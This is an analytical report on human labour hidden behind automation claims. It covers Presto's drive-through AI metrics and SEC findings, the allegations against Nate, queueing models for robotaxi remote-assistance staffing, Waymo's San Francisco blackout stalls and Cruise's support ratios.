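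In principle, venture capitalists are harder to impress than public shareholders because they can ask for operating data before they invest. But they may also rely more on a company's story about its future, because a young company has few profits to value. The allegations against Nate's founder suggest what he thought investors wanted, but they don't show how much lower the valuation would have been if he had admitted to using contractors. Some companies, such as the Swedish payments firm Klarna, pitch automation first to private investors and then to public investors when they list.

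Robotaxi businesses inside large companies are also difficult to study because changes in their value can be too small to detect in the parent's share price. If the robotaxi unit makes up 3 percent of its parent's value, a 10 percent rise in the unit's value lifts the parent's shares by only 0.3 percent, which is well within an ordinary day's movement.

### The reward managers expect

Executives decide on staffing cuts before they see how the market reacts, so the reward they expect matters more for a system's design than the reward they get. Ma reports that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to raise their company's value. Ma and colleagues also analysed about 10,000 earnings call transcripts and found that managers were consistently optimistic about AI, but that their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. Clifford quotes a colleague who observed that having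 fewer employees is becoming "a badge of honor" among the chief executives of America's largest companies.

This belief can persist even if the average reward is zero. Block's jump made headlines, but a share price that stays flat after a layoff is unlikely to. Executives may also have reason to expect their own company to do better than average, especially if they know its technology works.

Executive pay can add to the temptation. Suppose that one announcement in ten raises a company's value by 10 percent and the other nine lower it by 1.1 percent each. Shareholders who own all ten companies roughly break even. But an executive paid in share options may gain far more from the one success than from avoiding the nine small losses, because options gain value when the share price rises above a set level and are worth nothing at expiry if it is below that level.

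The change in a company's share price after it removes its safety drivers is therefore weak evidence of whether it did so for investors. If the price jumps, for example, the executives may have neither sought nor expected it.

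## What happened at Presto, which told investors its AI needed no human order takers?

Presto Automation is a Californian company that sells restaurants software for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025, the SEC issued an order against Presto that quotes messages between its executives. The order makes Presto the best-documented case of a company that promised investors full automation while people did the work. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

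### From tablets to voice

Presto started in 2008 with tablets that let diners pay at the table, and in 2021 the tablets still brought in most of its revenue. It was then preparing to go public by merging with Ventoux, a shell company that had raised money from the public to buy a business. According to the SEC, Presto played down the tablets and presented itself to investors as a technology company in a fast-growing market for AI order taking.

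At that point Presto had no voice software of its own to sell. It licensed software from another supplier, Hi Auto, installed it at its largest voice customer, the burger chain Checkers, and called it "our technology" in filings. Presto's own software reached restaurants in September 2022, the month the merger closed. At the same time, investors put in $55.5 million through a private placement, and about $49.8 million of that reached Presto.

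Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto filed five registration statements claiming that its product eliminated human order taking. In fact, the software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer. It could not process any order without that worker. In June 2023, Presto began to test a more advanced version that could finish some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70 percent of all orders.

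### A 95 percent rate with no automation

Presto told investors about "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent, a measure it also called "automated order completion." Presto counted an order as automated if no restaurant employee had to step in. If 100 customers ordered, remote workers entered every order, and restaurant employees had to help with five, Presto would report a rate of 95 percent, even though the software had completed none of the orders by itself.

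A page on Presto's website openly defines the non-intervention rate in terms of restaurant staff. That measure is sensible for a restaurant manager, who wants to know how often the crew must stop packing bags to take an order. Investors needed to know how much of the work Presto's remote workers did, because Presto paid them and their share of the work affected whether it could make a profit. Presto could even raise its non-intervention rate by hiring more remote workers or training them better.

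Presto's disclosures in late 2023 contain four very different rates for its own technology:

| What counts as automated | Restaurants included | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| No restaurant employee steps in | Best-performing sites | 95% or more |
| No restaurant employee steps in | All sites, on average | 85% |
| No remote worker enters the order | Pilot sites for the advanced version | About 30% |
| No remote worker enters the order | Most other sites | 0% |

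The rates in Presto's 2022 presentations, which ranged from 95 to 99 percent, came from Hi Auto's system at Checkers, and Presto had not verified them. Investors therefore could not use them to judge Presto's own engineering.

### Objections inside the company

Presto's executives knew how much the product depended on people. Human backup was part of the design from the start, and Presto was counting on it to reach the accuracy it wanted. In January 2022, one executive told another that accuracy was "not a major concern" with humans in the loop, meaning workers who check or complete what software does. The executive added that Presto would switch to its own technology only when it had "nailed" the human part.

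In October 2022, a senior Presto executive told colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because "it infers no supervision which isn't true", and the executives then discussed which term would be better. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was telling investors about "95%+ accuracy without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". That month, Presto published an investor presentation with non-intervention rates above 95 percent. Several other senior executives raised similar concerns, the SEC found, but the company did not correct the terms until it learned that the agency was investigating.

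These messages are strong evidence that Presto knew its metric could mislead people, but much weaker evidence about staffing, since the executives were arguing over wording. No one in the messages the SEC quotes proposes cutting remote workers to make the claim true.

The wording misled at least one analyst who covered Presto's shares. The analyst had assumed the rates included all human help, and learned otherwise only from a prospectus supplement in November 2023.

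### The disclosures and the cash crisis

Presto disclosed its use of remote workers in stages. In October 2023, it told investors that off-site workers entered, reviewed and corrected orders. In November, it said over 70 percent of orders needed them. In December, it clarified that this figure came from its few pilot sites and that workers handled every order at most of the other sites. Presto aimed to triple its deployments to 1,200 restaurants the following year, according to The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans*.

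By then the company was running out of money. It laid off 17 percent of its full-time employees in November 2023 and another 18 percent of its workforce in March 2024. It failed to secure the tablet contract renewals its lender had required, and its shares traded below a dollar for so long that Nasdaq sent it a warning. Presto's *Form 10-Q* (2024), its report for the quarter to March, described "severe liquidity challenges" and projected that its cash would last only until 15 May.

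The software was improving, however. According to the same report, the advanced version completed about 46 percent of orders without a worker entering them, up from about 30 percent a few months earlier. But only 55 of the 163 restaurants then using Presto's own technology had this version, and remote workers still supervised the orders there.

### Pure AI and the confidence threshold

On 7 May 2024, Presto announced Pure AI, a version that worked without the remote workers. When the software detects that it cannot complete an order, it passes the customer straight to a restaurant employee. Presto was still running a live test, and it did not respond when Restaurant Dive, a trade publication, asked how it had made the software more autonomous.

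Gee Lefevre, who had become interim chief executive in February, gave part of the answer in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. He said Presto had "changed its confidence intervals" to give the software more freedom to carry on with an order. He seems to have meant the confidence threshold, the score below which the software is set to request human help, rather than a confidence interval in the statistical sense, which is a range of plausible values.

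Suppose 100 customers order, and the software gives each order a score for how likely it is to be right. It scores 50 orders at 0.98, 30 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.7. If the scores are accurate, the software will on average get one order wrong in the first group, three in the second and six in the third. Suppose also that people make no mistakes with the orders they take over.

| Threshold | Orders passed to a person | Orders the software finishes | Wrong orders |
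|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 raises the automation rate from 50 to 80 percent and quadruples the number of wrong orders. The increase in errors is larger if the software is overconfident and smaller if people make mistakes too.

On Presto's earnings call later in May, Lefevre told investors that "AI efficiency" at the first Pure AI site had risen from around 50 percent to around 80 percent. As the example shows, a lower threshold alone could produce such a rise, but so could better software. An error rate would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Lefevre did not give one. He had also declined to give Restaurant Business exact performance figures.

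A lower threshold may be reasonable. If passing an order to a person costs 50 cents and a wrong order costs $5, the software should hand off the order only when the chance of an error exceeds 10 percent, which means a threshold of 0.9. But the company that sets the threshold may not bear both costs in full. If it pays the full 50 cents for help but only $1 of the damage from each wrong order, its own costs are lowest at a threshold of 0.5. Most wrong drive-through orders cost little, though missing a request to leave out an allergen could cause serious harm.

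### Was human help holding back the software?

Lefevre argued that remote workers often stepped in before the software could finish. He thought this made the software look less capable than it was and kept it from encountering the unusual orders it needed to learn from.

The first part of the argument is plausible. If workers took over orders that the software would have got right, the 46 percent rate understated its ability. The second part depends on how the software learns. When a remote worker corrects an order, Presto can record both what the customer said and what the software should have entered. With Pure AI, Presto needs a customer or a restaurant employee to notice and report a mistake. Removing the workers gives the software more attempts to learn from but probably fewer corrections.

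Presto was also testing a mode that kept workers on standby, which Lefevre called "unsupervised AI". The software leads the order and brings in a worker from a shared pool if a problem arises. He reported that efficiency in this mode had risen from around 45 percent to 70 percent at the initial test locations. Pure AI gained 30 percentage points and this mode gained 25, so most of the improvement seems to have been possible with remote workers still available. The comparison is rough because it rests on very few restaurants and an undefined measure. Lefevre had worried that workers who joined an order halfway through would have too little time to read it, but he said the results were better than expected.

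Pure AI largely shifted human backup from remote workers to restaurant employees. If "AI efficiency" means the share of orders that the software finishes alone, restaurant employees had to help with about 20 of every 100 orders at the test site. Under the old system, they had helped with an average of 15. Pure AI may therefore have looked worse on the non-intervention rate that Presto had previously advertised, but much better to anyone who wanted the remote workers gone.

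The restaurant's employees also prepare food and serve other customers, so they probably have the least time for escalations when the queue is longest. Presto offered a "snooze" function that let a restaurant switch the software off and take orders manually, for instance for 30 minutes during a rush. This fallback is reasonable but works only if the restaurant still employs enough people to take the orders.

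### What became of Presto

Pure AI did not rescue the company's finances. No analyst asked a question on the May earnings call. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024, and the company defaulted on its loan in September. *AI supplier Presto is sold to group including lender, former investor*, in Restaurant Business, reported that the lender, Metropolitan Partners, foreclosed. It also reported that a group including Metropolitan and an earlier investor, Remus Capital, bought the business. The new owners put in $18 million and kept the staff and customers.

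Presto then grew, and by January 2026 it was working with 12 restaurant brands at hundreds of locations, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto raises $10M to fuel its AI drive-thru system*. Co-founder Krishna Gupta said order accuracy had improved but declined to give a number. Investors provided another $10 million in September 2026, according to QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026). Presto's customers evidently found its product good enough to keep using, but without accuracy figures it is impossible to tell whether removing the remote workers led to more wrong orders, or for how long.

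Outside tests of AI order taking have found lower automation rates than Presto once advertised. Mystery shoppers at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's found that AI completed 40 percent of orders without an employee stepping in, double the previous year's rate, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The sample was probably small, since Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) describes 120 AI orders at three brands. Shoppers also cannot tell whether somebody in another country is entering the order, so these tests may count such orders as automated, as Presto's metric did. Checkers also still measures progress by how often its restaurant crews step in, and says the share of orders needing their help has halved since January.

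### Did the investor narrative change the design?

Presto meets the first of the four tests, because its promise came before the change. In October 2022 it claimed to have eliminated human order taking, and 19 months later it announced Pure AI. In between, it disclosed that people were doing most of the work, so Pure AI was not a rush to meet a deadline that investors still expected the company to keep. It may have been a response to the embarrassing disclosures, since Lefevre told Restaurant Business that there had been too much talk about Presto's financing and too little about its technology.

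On the second test, the change improved the number Presto gave investors, while the company did not disclose the error rate. Presto had also warned participating restaurants that Pure AI would probably perform worse at first. This fits the pattern of a firm improving a visible metric at the expense of a hidden one, though Presto expected the drop in performance to be temporary.

The third test is whether the direct saving was too small to explain the change, since a rival explanation is that Presto could no longer afford the workers. In the quarter to March 2024, Presto had an operating loss of $15.3 million. The workers' pay was part of a $1.6 million cost category that also included hardware, shipping and installation. Even if that whole category had been wages, dismissing every remote worker would have cut the loss by only about 11 percent. General and administrative costs, increased by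 legal and audit fees, were $10.8 million. Remote workers were not the main reason Presto was running out of money, and removing them from a single test site saved almost nothing.

But the workers may have made it impossible for Presto to profit as it grew. Lefevre valued a possible expansion to nearly 500 restaurants at nearly $10 million a year, or about $20,000 per restaurant. If a remote worker costs $5 an hour and a drive-through needs cover 16 hours a day, one worker per restaurant would cost $29,200 a year, more than the restaurant would pay Presto. With one worker for every three restaurants, wages would still take about half of the revenue. Presto itself listed the number of remote workers as a business risk. Even a company with no interest in its share price would have wanted to reduce that number, so Presto fails the third test.

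The fourth test calls for documents or witnesses, and the evidence is mixed. Lefevre told Restaurant Business that removing people would help the software learn. On the earnings call, he said that gradually eliminating humans in the loop would improve margins and bring profitability sooner, although he still expected humans to play "a crucial role". The SEC's order does not discuss Pure AI, so it contains no internal messages about why Presto chose that design.

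Presto is strong evidence that an investor narrative can lead a company to distort a metric and hide its workers, but weak evidence that it can lead a company to remove them. Lower costs per restaurant are enough to explain the removal. Cutting costs and appealing to investors are also hard to separate as motives here, because Presto needed new money every few weeks and better margins were part of what it offered investors. The timing of the Pure AI announcement looks more clearly aimed at investors than the product's design does. Presto publicised Pure AI while testing it at one location, two weeks before reporting its results and while looking for somebody to take over its debt.

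### Thick but hidden backup at Nate

Presto relied most heavily on human backup, with a worker on every order its own software handled, while it was claiming to have none. The shopping app Nate allegedly did more to conceal its automation rate. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, told employees to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, calling the data a trade secret. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleges in a parallel civil case that he claimed automation rates above 90 percent and had engineers stand by to complete test purchases during demonstrations. Saniger raised more than $40 million.

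A natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left Nate with a backlog of purchases, and Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania to back up the company's hidden workforce, according to the indictment, which PhilSTAR Life quotes. Around the same time, he allegedly ordered engineers to build simple bots for the holiday season, after telling investors that Nate did not use them.

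If the allegations are true, Nate could not have reduced its human backup to match what it told investors, because purchases would have stopped. Because the company kept this backup secret, investors could not work out what each purchase cost it, and customers could not know that people in a call centre were completing their orders. In 2022, about three years before the charges, The Information reported on Nate's use of human labour (Fortune, 2025).

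A company whose software can do almost nothing alone has to keep its workers, whatever it tells investors. Cutting them becomes tempting once the software handles most cases and the remaining errors are rare enough to overlook. Presto's first version was far from that point, but by the time of Pure AI the company could plausibly believe its software was getting close.

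## How few people can stand behind a fleet of automated machines?

A fleet needs enough people to handle its machines' routine requests for help, plus a reserve for times when many requests arrive at once. The first number is fairly easy to calculate with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The size of the reserve depends on how often failures share a cause. For example, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stood at the dark lights waiting for responses to their requests.

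### Offered load and the chance of waiting

The offered load is the average number of workers that requests would keep busy if no request ever had to wait:

offered load = machines × requests per machine per hour × hours per request

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Its blog post from the same day, *Advice, not control* (2026), confirms both figures. Waymo and its competitors refuse to publish how often their cars send requests for help, so the request rates in the example below are only illustrative.

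Suppose that all 3,000 cars are on the road, that each asks one question per hour, and that each answer takes a minute. The offered load is 3,000 × 1 × 1/60 = 50. Fifty workers would not be enough, because requests bunch together by chance. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing, gives the probability that a request has to wait when c workers face a load of a:

P(wait) = Q / (F + Q)

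F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

Q = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

Here c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1. F is the total weight of the situations in which at least one worker is free, and Q is the total weight of those in which every worker is busy. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most answers are short and a few are long, and that nobody gives up waiting. It works only if the number of workers is greater than the load.

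With 70 workers and a load of 50, about 0.5 percent of requests wait, for an average of three seconds. Erlang C also assumes an unlimited supply of cars. In a real fleet, a car that has stopped to wait sends no new requests, which lowers the share of requests that wait to about 0.3 percent.

At 80 cars per worker, the same fleet would have 37 or 38 workers for a load of 50. The queue would grow until so many cars had stopped that new questions slowed to a rate the workers could handle. By then, an answer would take about 20 minutes and a quarter of the fleet would be standing still. If the cars asked half as often, the load would be 25 and the same workers would cope easily. Whether 80 cars per worker is workable therefore depends on how often the cars ask questions, which companies keep secret.

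### Why large pools need less spare staff

For large pools, a simple rule gives nearly the same answer as Erlang C:

c ≈ a + β√a

The first term covers the average load, and the second is the reserve for random variation. A company picks a higher β if it wants fewer requests to wait. The square root appears because the number of requests in progress has a standard deviation of about √a, so a load 100 times as large has random variation only ten times as large.

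The table applies the rule with β = 2, again assuming one request per hour and one minute per answer. In each row, about 3 or 4 percent of requests wait.

| Cars | Offered load | Workers | Spare workers as a share of load | Cars per worker |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 65 | 30% | 46 |
| 30,000 | 500 | 545 | 9% | 55 |

A company can therefore go from 30 cars per worker to 55 by growing, even if its cars never improve. The ratio rises because workers spend less time idle. They are busy half the time in the smallest fleet and 92 percent of the time in the largest. An investor who sees the ratio rise may credit the software for an effect of scale.

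Pooling produces this saving. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) compares one shared queue with many separate ones. With separate queues, a worker can sit idle while a request waits in another worker's queue. Waymo's assistants work from a shared pool and return to it after each answer, usually within seconds. However, Waymo matches each request only with an assistant certified to handle it and reserves the most complex tasks for a team in the United States, so far fewer than the pool's 70 assistants can take some requests.

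The saving also leaves a large fleet less able to absorb a rise in requests. In the table, the fleet of 300 cars reaches its limit when the request rate doubles, but the fleet of 30,000 reaches it after a rise of only 9 percent. The square-root rule protects a large pool well when requests are independent, but very badly when one cause affects all the cars together. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) examines how to adapt the rule when demand is more volatile than planners expected.

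### Could 19,072 people support all American driving?

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, modeled remote staffing for large fleets in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He estimated that supporting all driving in the United States would take 19,072 remote operators working in shifts.

The estimate assumes that every vehicle is automated, that each needs help once per 397 hours of operation, and that each request takes five minutes. Americans' vehicles run for 101 billion hours a year, so on average about 12 million are on the road at any time, and only about 2,400 operators would be handling requests. Most of the 19,072 operators must therefore be off shift or, presumably, there to cover the busiest hours.

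The request rate is the weakest assumption. It comes from Waymo's test cars in California in 2018 and counts disengagements, when a car left automated mode. A driverless car may also request advice while still driving, even when it could probably continue without it. With one request per hour and one minute per answer, the average load would be about 80 times as high. Goodall's calculation shows that remote support for a whole country could be affordable if cars rarely need it and need it independently of one another.

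*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) estimates that if a government closed Boston's roads to automated cars in an emergency, up to 147,000 cars could need a remote driver at the same time. Even if all 19,072 operators in the country stopped their other work, they could help only about one car in eight.

### When requests arrive together

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies requests for help that arrive in batches rather than one at a time. In the form of support it studies, a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its data to a remote centre. Software there simulates many ways the scene might develop, and different workers choose a path for each. When the car arrives, it can look up the answer that best fits what happened. One car therefore creates a large batch of small tasks, and sending the same task to several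 workers for accuracy makes the batch larger.

Daw and colleagues prove that when the batches and the workforce are both large, the number of unfinished tasks behaves like the water level in a reservoir, rising suddenly with each batch and then falling as the workers finish tasks. A company should employ enough people that the number of unfinished tasks rarely exceeds what they can handle. Daw and colleagues find staffing this way much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every vehicle, even when many workers serve one car.

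A company needs more spare staff when tasks arrive in batches. At a load of 50, the number of tasks in progress has a standard deviation of about 7 if tasks arrive singly and about 17 if they arrive in groups of ten. With β = 2, the number of spare staff needed rises from 14 to 33. But the model assumes that each batch comes from a single car and that different cars need help at different times. A blackout is worse because hundreds of cars request help at once and continue to do so for hours.

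To see the effect, return to the 3,000 cars and 70 workers. Suppose that 800 of the cars are in a city where something goes wrong, and that each now asks a question after every six minutes of driving. The other 2,200 still ask once an hour. If R is the average response time in minutes, including the minute it takes to answer, the queue settles when

800 / (6 + R) + 2,200 / (60 + R) = 70

The left side is the number of questions per minute, and the right side is the number that 70 workers can answer. The solution is about 14 minutes. By then, about 560 of the 800 cars in the affected city have stopped, along with about 415 of the 2,200 cars in other cities, where nothing has gone wrong. Sharing a pool of workers greatly reduces the staff needed on an ordinary day, but it also lets a failure in one city stop cars in all the others.

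A company can limit the spread by changing who gets help first:

| Arrangement of the 70 workers | Response time in affected city | Cars stopped there | Cars stopped elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared pool, first come, first served | 14 minutes | 560 | 415 |
| Separate teams of 19 and 51 | 36 minutes | 690 | 35 |
| Shared pool, other cities first | 18 minutes | 600 | 35 |

Serving the other cities first cuts the total number of stopped cars from about 975 to 635 without adding workers, because an answer there keeps a car moving for an hour, compared with only six minutes in the affected city. But a stopped car in the affected city may be blocking an ambulance, so a sensible order of priority also has to consider what each car is obstructing.

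Changing the order in which workers answer requests would not fix the shortage. Answering everyone promptly would keep about 150 workers busy, more than twice as many as the company has on duty.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of them had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

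Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But in some cases, a car first sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

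For the first few hours they seem to have worked again. Waymo detected dark traffic signals as early as noon and reported no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when confirmation requests rose far above normal. Response times lengthened, and some cars stayed at intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot. Some cars had been returning since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at Waymo's own facilities. The company resumed service the next day outside the areas that still lacked power.

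The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They also made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to move the car in the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

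Waymo was slow to release these numbers. At a January conference before the commission, its representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company at first claimed the number of stoppages was confidential, but disclosed it three weeks later.

The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) report 42 incidents involving automated cars that evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another fully blocked a street near an active fire. Cars blocked public transport in seven of the incidents, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency warns that its records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it cannot always separate the harm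 done by the cars from the harm done by the outage.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Cars already on the street still had to get off it, and Waymo let passengers finish their trips.

Emergency dispatchers also had to queue on the phone. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road. A similar failure had occurred in the city on 8 June, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

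### Too few workers or too many questions?

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called a March 2026 city hearing on the blackout, concluded there that Waymo needed more staff and a way to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo's main answer was instead to have the cars stop requesting human help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights.

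There is fairly good evidence that the questions were largely unnecessary. Waymo says its cars can recognise a dead signal confidently in most contexts, and they had crossed many that afternoon before the backlog formed. The company had kept a precaution from its early days as its fleet grew, without checking what would happen if hundreds of cars used it at once. Waymo says it is "refining" the checks to match its current scale.

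A rough calculation also suggests that the total work was manageable. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, 70 assistants could have done them in 100 minutes. But the figure of 70 is for February, not the night of the blackout. Some assistants may have lacked the right certification, and others had to answer requests from cars in other cities. The requests also came in a burst whose size Waymo has not disclosed, so nobody outside the company can say how many workers would have been enough.

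Poor management of the queue may have made matters worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of workers alone would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so responding to the car at the back was useless until somebody had freed the one in front. Other experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connections, but Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests.

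Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That fits the late response, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, but it understates the role of the design. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. This fallback apparently did not apply when the connection worked but the assistants were busy. On the night of the blackout, the cars could evidently still send requests, and they waited in the road for replies.

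Other companies describe designs for this case. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told Markey that if an assistant fails to respond for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox said it monitors how busy its assistants are and can offer fewer cars to customers, add staff or move requests to another centre. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither had faced an event like San Francisco's with a fleet as large as Waymo's.

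How a car behaves while it waits also matters for its automation level. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3, where the system still relies on a person to take over when prompted. On that view, Waymo's cars needed their assistants for more than convenience.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer questions. According to SFCTA, Waymo also described a system for prioritizing problems and more training for hotline staff. The company declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

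Having machines send fewer questions to people can improve a system, or it can hide uncertainty, as Presto's lower confidence threshold may have done. Waymo's change is better justified, because data showing that a whole district has lost power helps explain why a traffic light is dark. To confirm that the change is safe, an outsider would still need to know how often cars cross dark intersections wrongly, with and without a human check.

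The change also addresses only one cause of failure. In November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Confirmation from an assistant would not have made those streets passable. Five days later, the company paused service again before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Taking cars off the road in advance reduces the load without any hiring, but it requires a forecast, which is not available for earthquakes or substation fires.

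A company needs people in reserve for those events. In the worked example, doubling the staff from 70 to 140 would cut the response time from 14 minutes to under two. At $30 an hour, keeping 70 more workers on duty around the clock would cost about $18 million a year, mostly for time when they aren't needed. A trained on-call team would cost less but take time to assemble, and the worst of the San Francisco backlog built up within an hour.

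Better cars make this reserve harder to justify. Waymo told Markey that its cars send fewer and fewer requests for help per mile, and that its staffing will change accordingly. Suppose the ordinary load in the example fell from 50 to 10. Under the square-root rule, the company would then need 17 workers instead of 65, but 800 cars in a blackout would still require well over 100 workers. If a company staffs for average demand, its reserve will shrink as its technology improves, even if it has made no promises to investors.

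The blackout is therefore poor evidence that an investor narrative led Waymo to reduce its human backup. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff, and no public document links the figure of 70 to a promise of full automation. The confirmation checks also made the cars look more dependent on people than they needed to be, which a company trying to impress investors would want to avoid.

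### The same arithmetic in a call centre

Call centres face the same problem when an automated agent handles routine conversations. Suppose customers start 10,000 conversations an hour, the agent completes 95 percent of them, and each of the rest takes a person six minutes. The load is 500 × 0.1 = 50, as in the robotaxi example. If a billing error or a wave of cancelled flights lowers the automation rate to 85 percent, the load triples to 150, although the rate investors see has fallen by only ten points. The basic formula is also less accurate for call centres. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) notes that this formula, Erlang C, assumes every customer waits until somebody answers. In practice, some hang up, which shortens the queue and can hide understaffing.

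## What stood behind Cruise's driverless cars while GM promised investors growth?

In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise was expanding quickly, and GM had given investors large revenue targets for it. But the crash is a poor example of understaffing, because Cruise had far more remote assistants per car than Waymo has now. It better illustrates how little remote staff can do in an emergency that lasts a few seconds.

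### From $50 billion to six cities

At an investor event in October 2021, General Motors (2021) presented a plan to double its annual revenue by 2030 while widening its profit margins. Chief executive Mary Barra said Cruise could bring in up to $50 billion a year by then, according to *On GM & Cruise* by Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco. Cruise was burning through $2 billion a year. Riggs thought Barra's claim had some basis and said it probably assumed that Cruise would expand at full speed and launch the Origin, a larger driverless van.

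Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, left at the end of 2021. He had argued with Barra over when Cruise should sell shares to the public, according to Mathews's *In a single night* (2024), a Fortune account of Cruise's collapse. Co-founder Kyle Vogt replaced him.

On GM's July 2023 earnings call, Vogt told investors that Cruise had 390 driverless cars running at once (transcript in MarketBeat, *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report*, 2023). He promised "several times this scale within the next six months" and commercial service in up to six cities within 12 weeks. Over the previous six months, rides had grown by an average of 49 percent a month, and the operating cost per mile had fallen by 15 percent a month.

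Over half a year, those rates multiply rides nearly elevenfold and cut the cost per mile by 62 percent. If miles grew as fast as rides, total operating costs still roughly quadrupled. Cruise could therefore report a steep fall in cost per mile while hiring more support staff. Vogt credited infrastructure, better processes and automation, and did not mention remote assistants in his prepared remarks.

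In August, GM's chief financial officer, Paul Jacobson, said Cruise had "largely solved all the technology challenges" and still expected $1 billion in revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters report quoted in *GM reports battery problems but self driving Cruise doing well*. Cruise was giving just over 10,000 rides a week. Assuming $15 a ride, that is about $8 million a year, so Cruise needed nearly 130 times as much revenue within about two years to meet the target.

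### Four measures of Cruise's human backup

In November 2023, a month after the crash, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 support workers per vehicle. Vogt replied on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex urban areas, and that there was no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* relays his comment, along with a company spokesperson's statement that there was typically one remote assistance session every four to five miles and one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

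The table applies these figures to a fleet of 400 cars, about the size of Cruise's in the summer of 2023.

| Reported figure | What it counts | In a fleet of 400 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per vehicle | All support staff | 600 workers |
| One assistant per 15–20 cars | Remote assistants on duty | 20–27 assistants |
| 2–4% of the time | Share of road time with a session open | 8–16 cars in a session at any moment |
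| Every 4–5 miles | How often a session starts | 80–100 sessions per 400 miles driven |

The figures are compatible. Mathews reported that Cruise's operations centre in Scottsdale, Arizona, also housed customer service, crisis management and roadside dispatch. To cover every shift for 400 cars, Cruise would have needed to employ roughly 85 to 110 remote assistants, less than a fifth of the workforce the Times figure implies.

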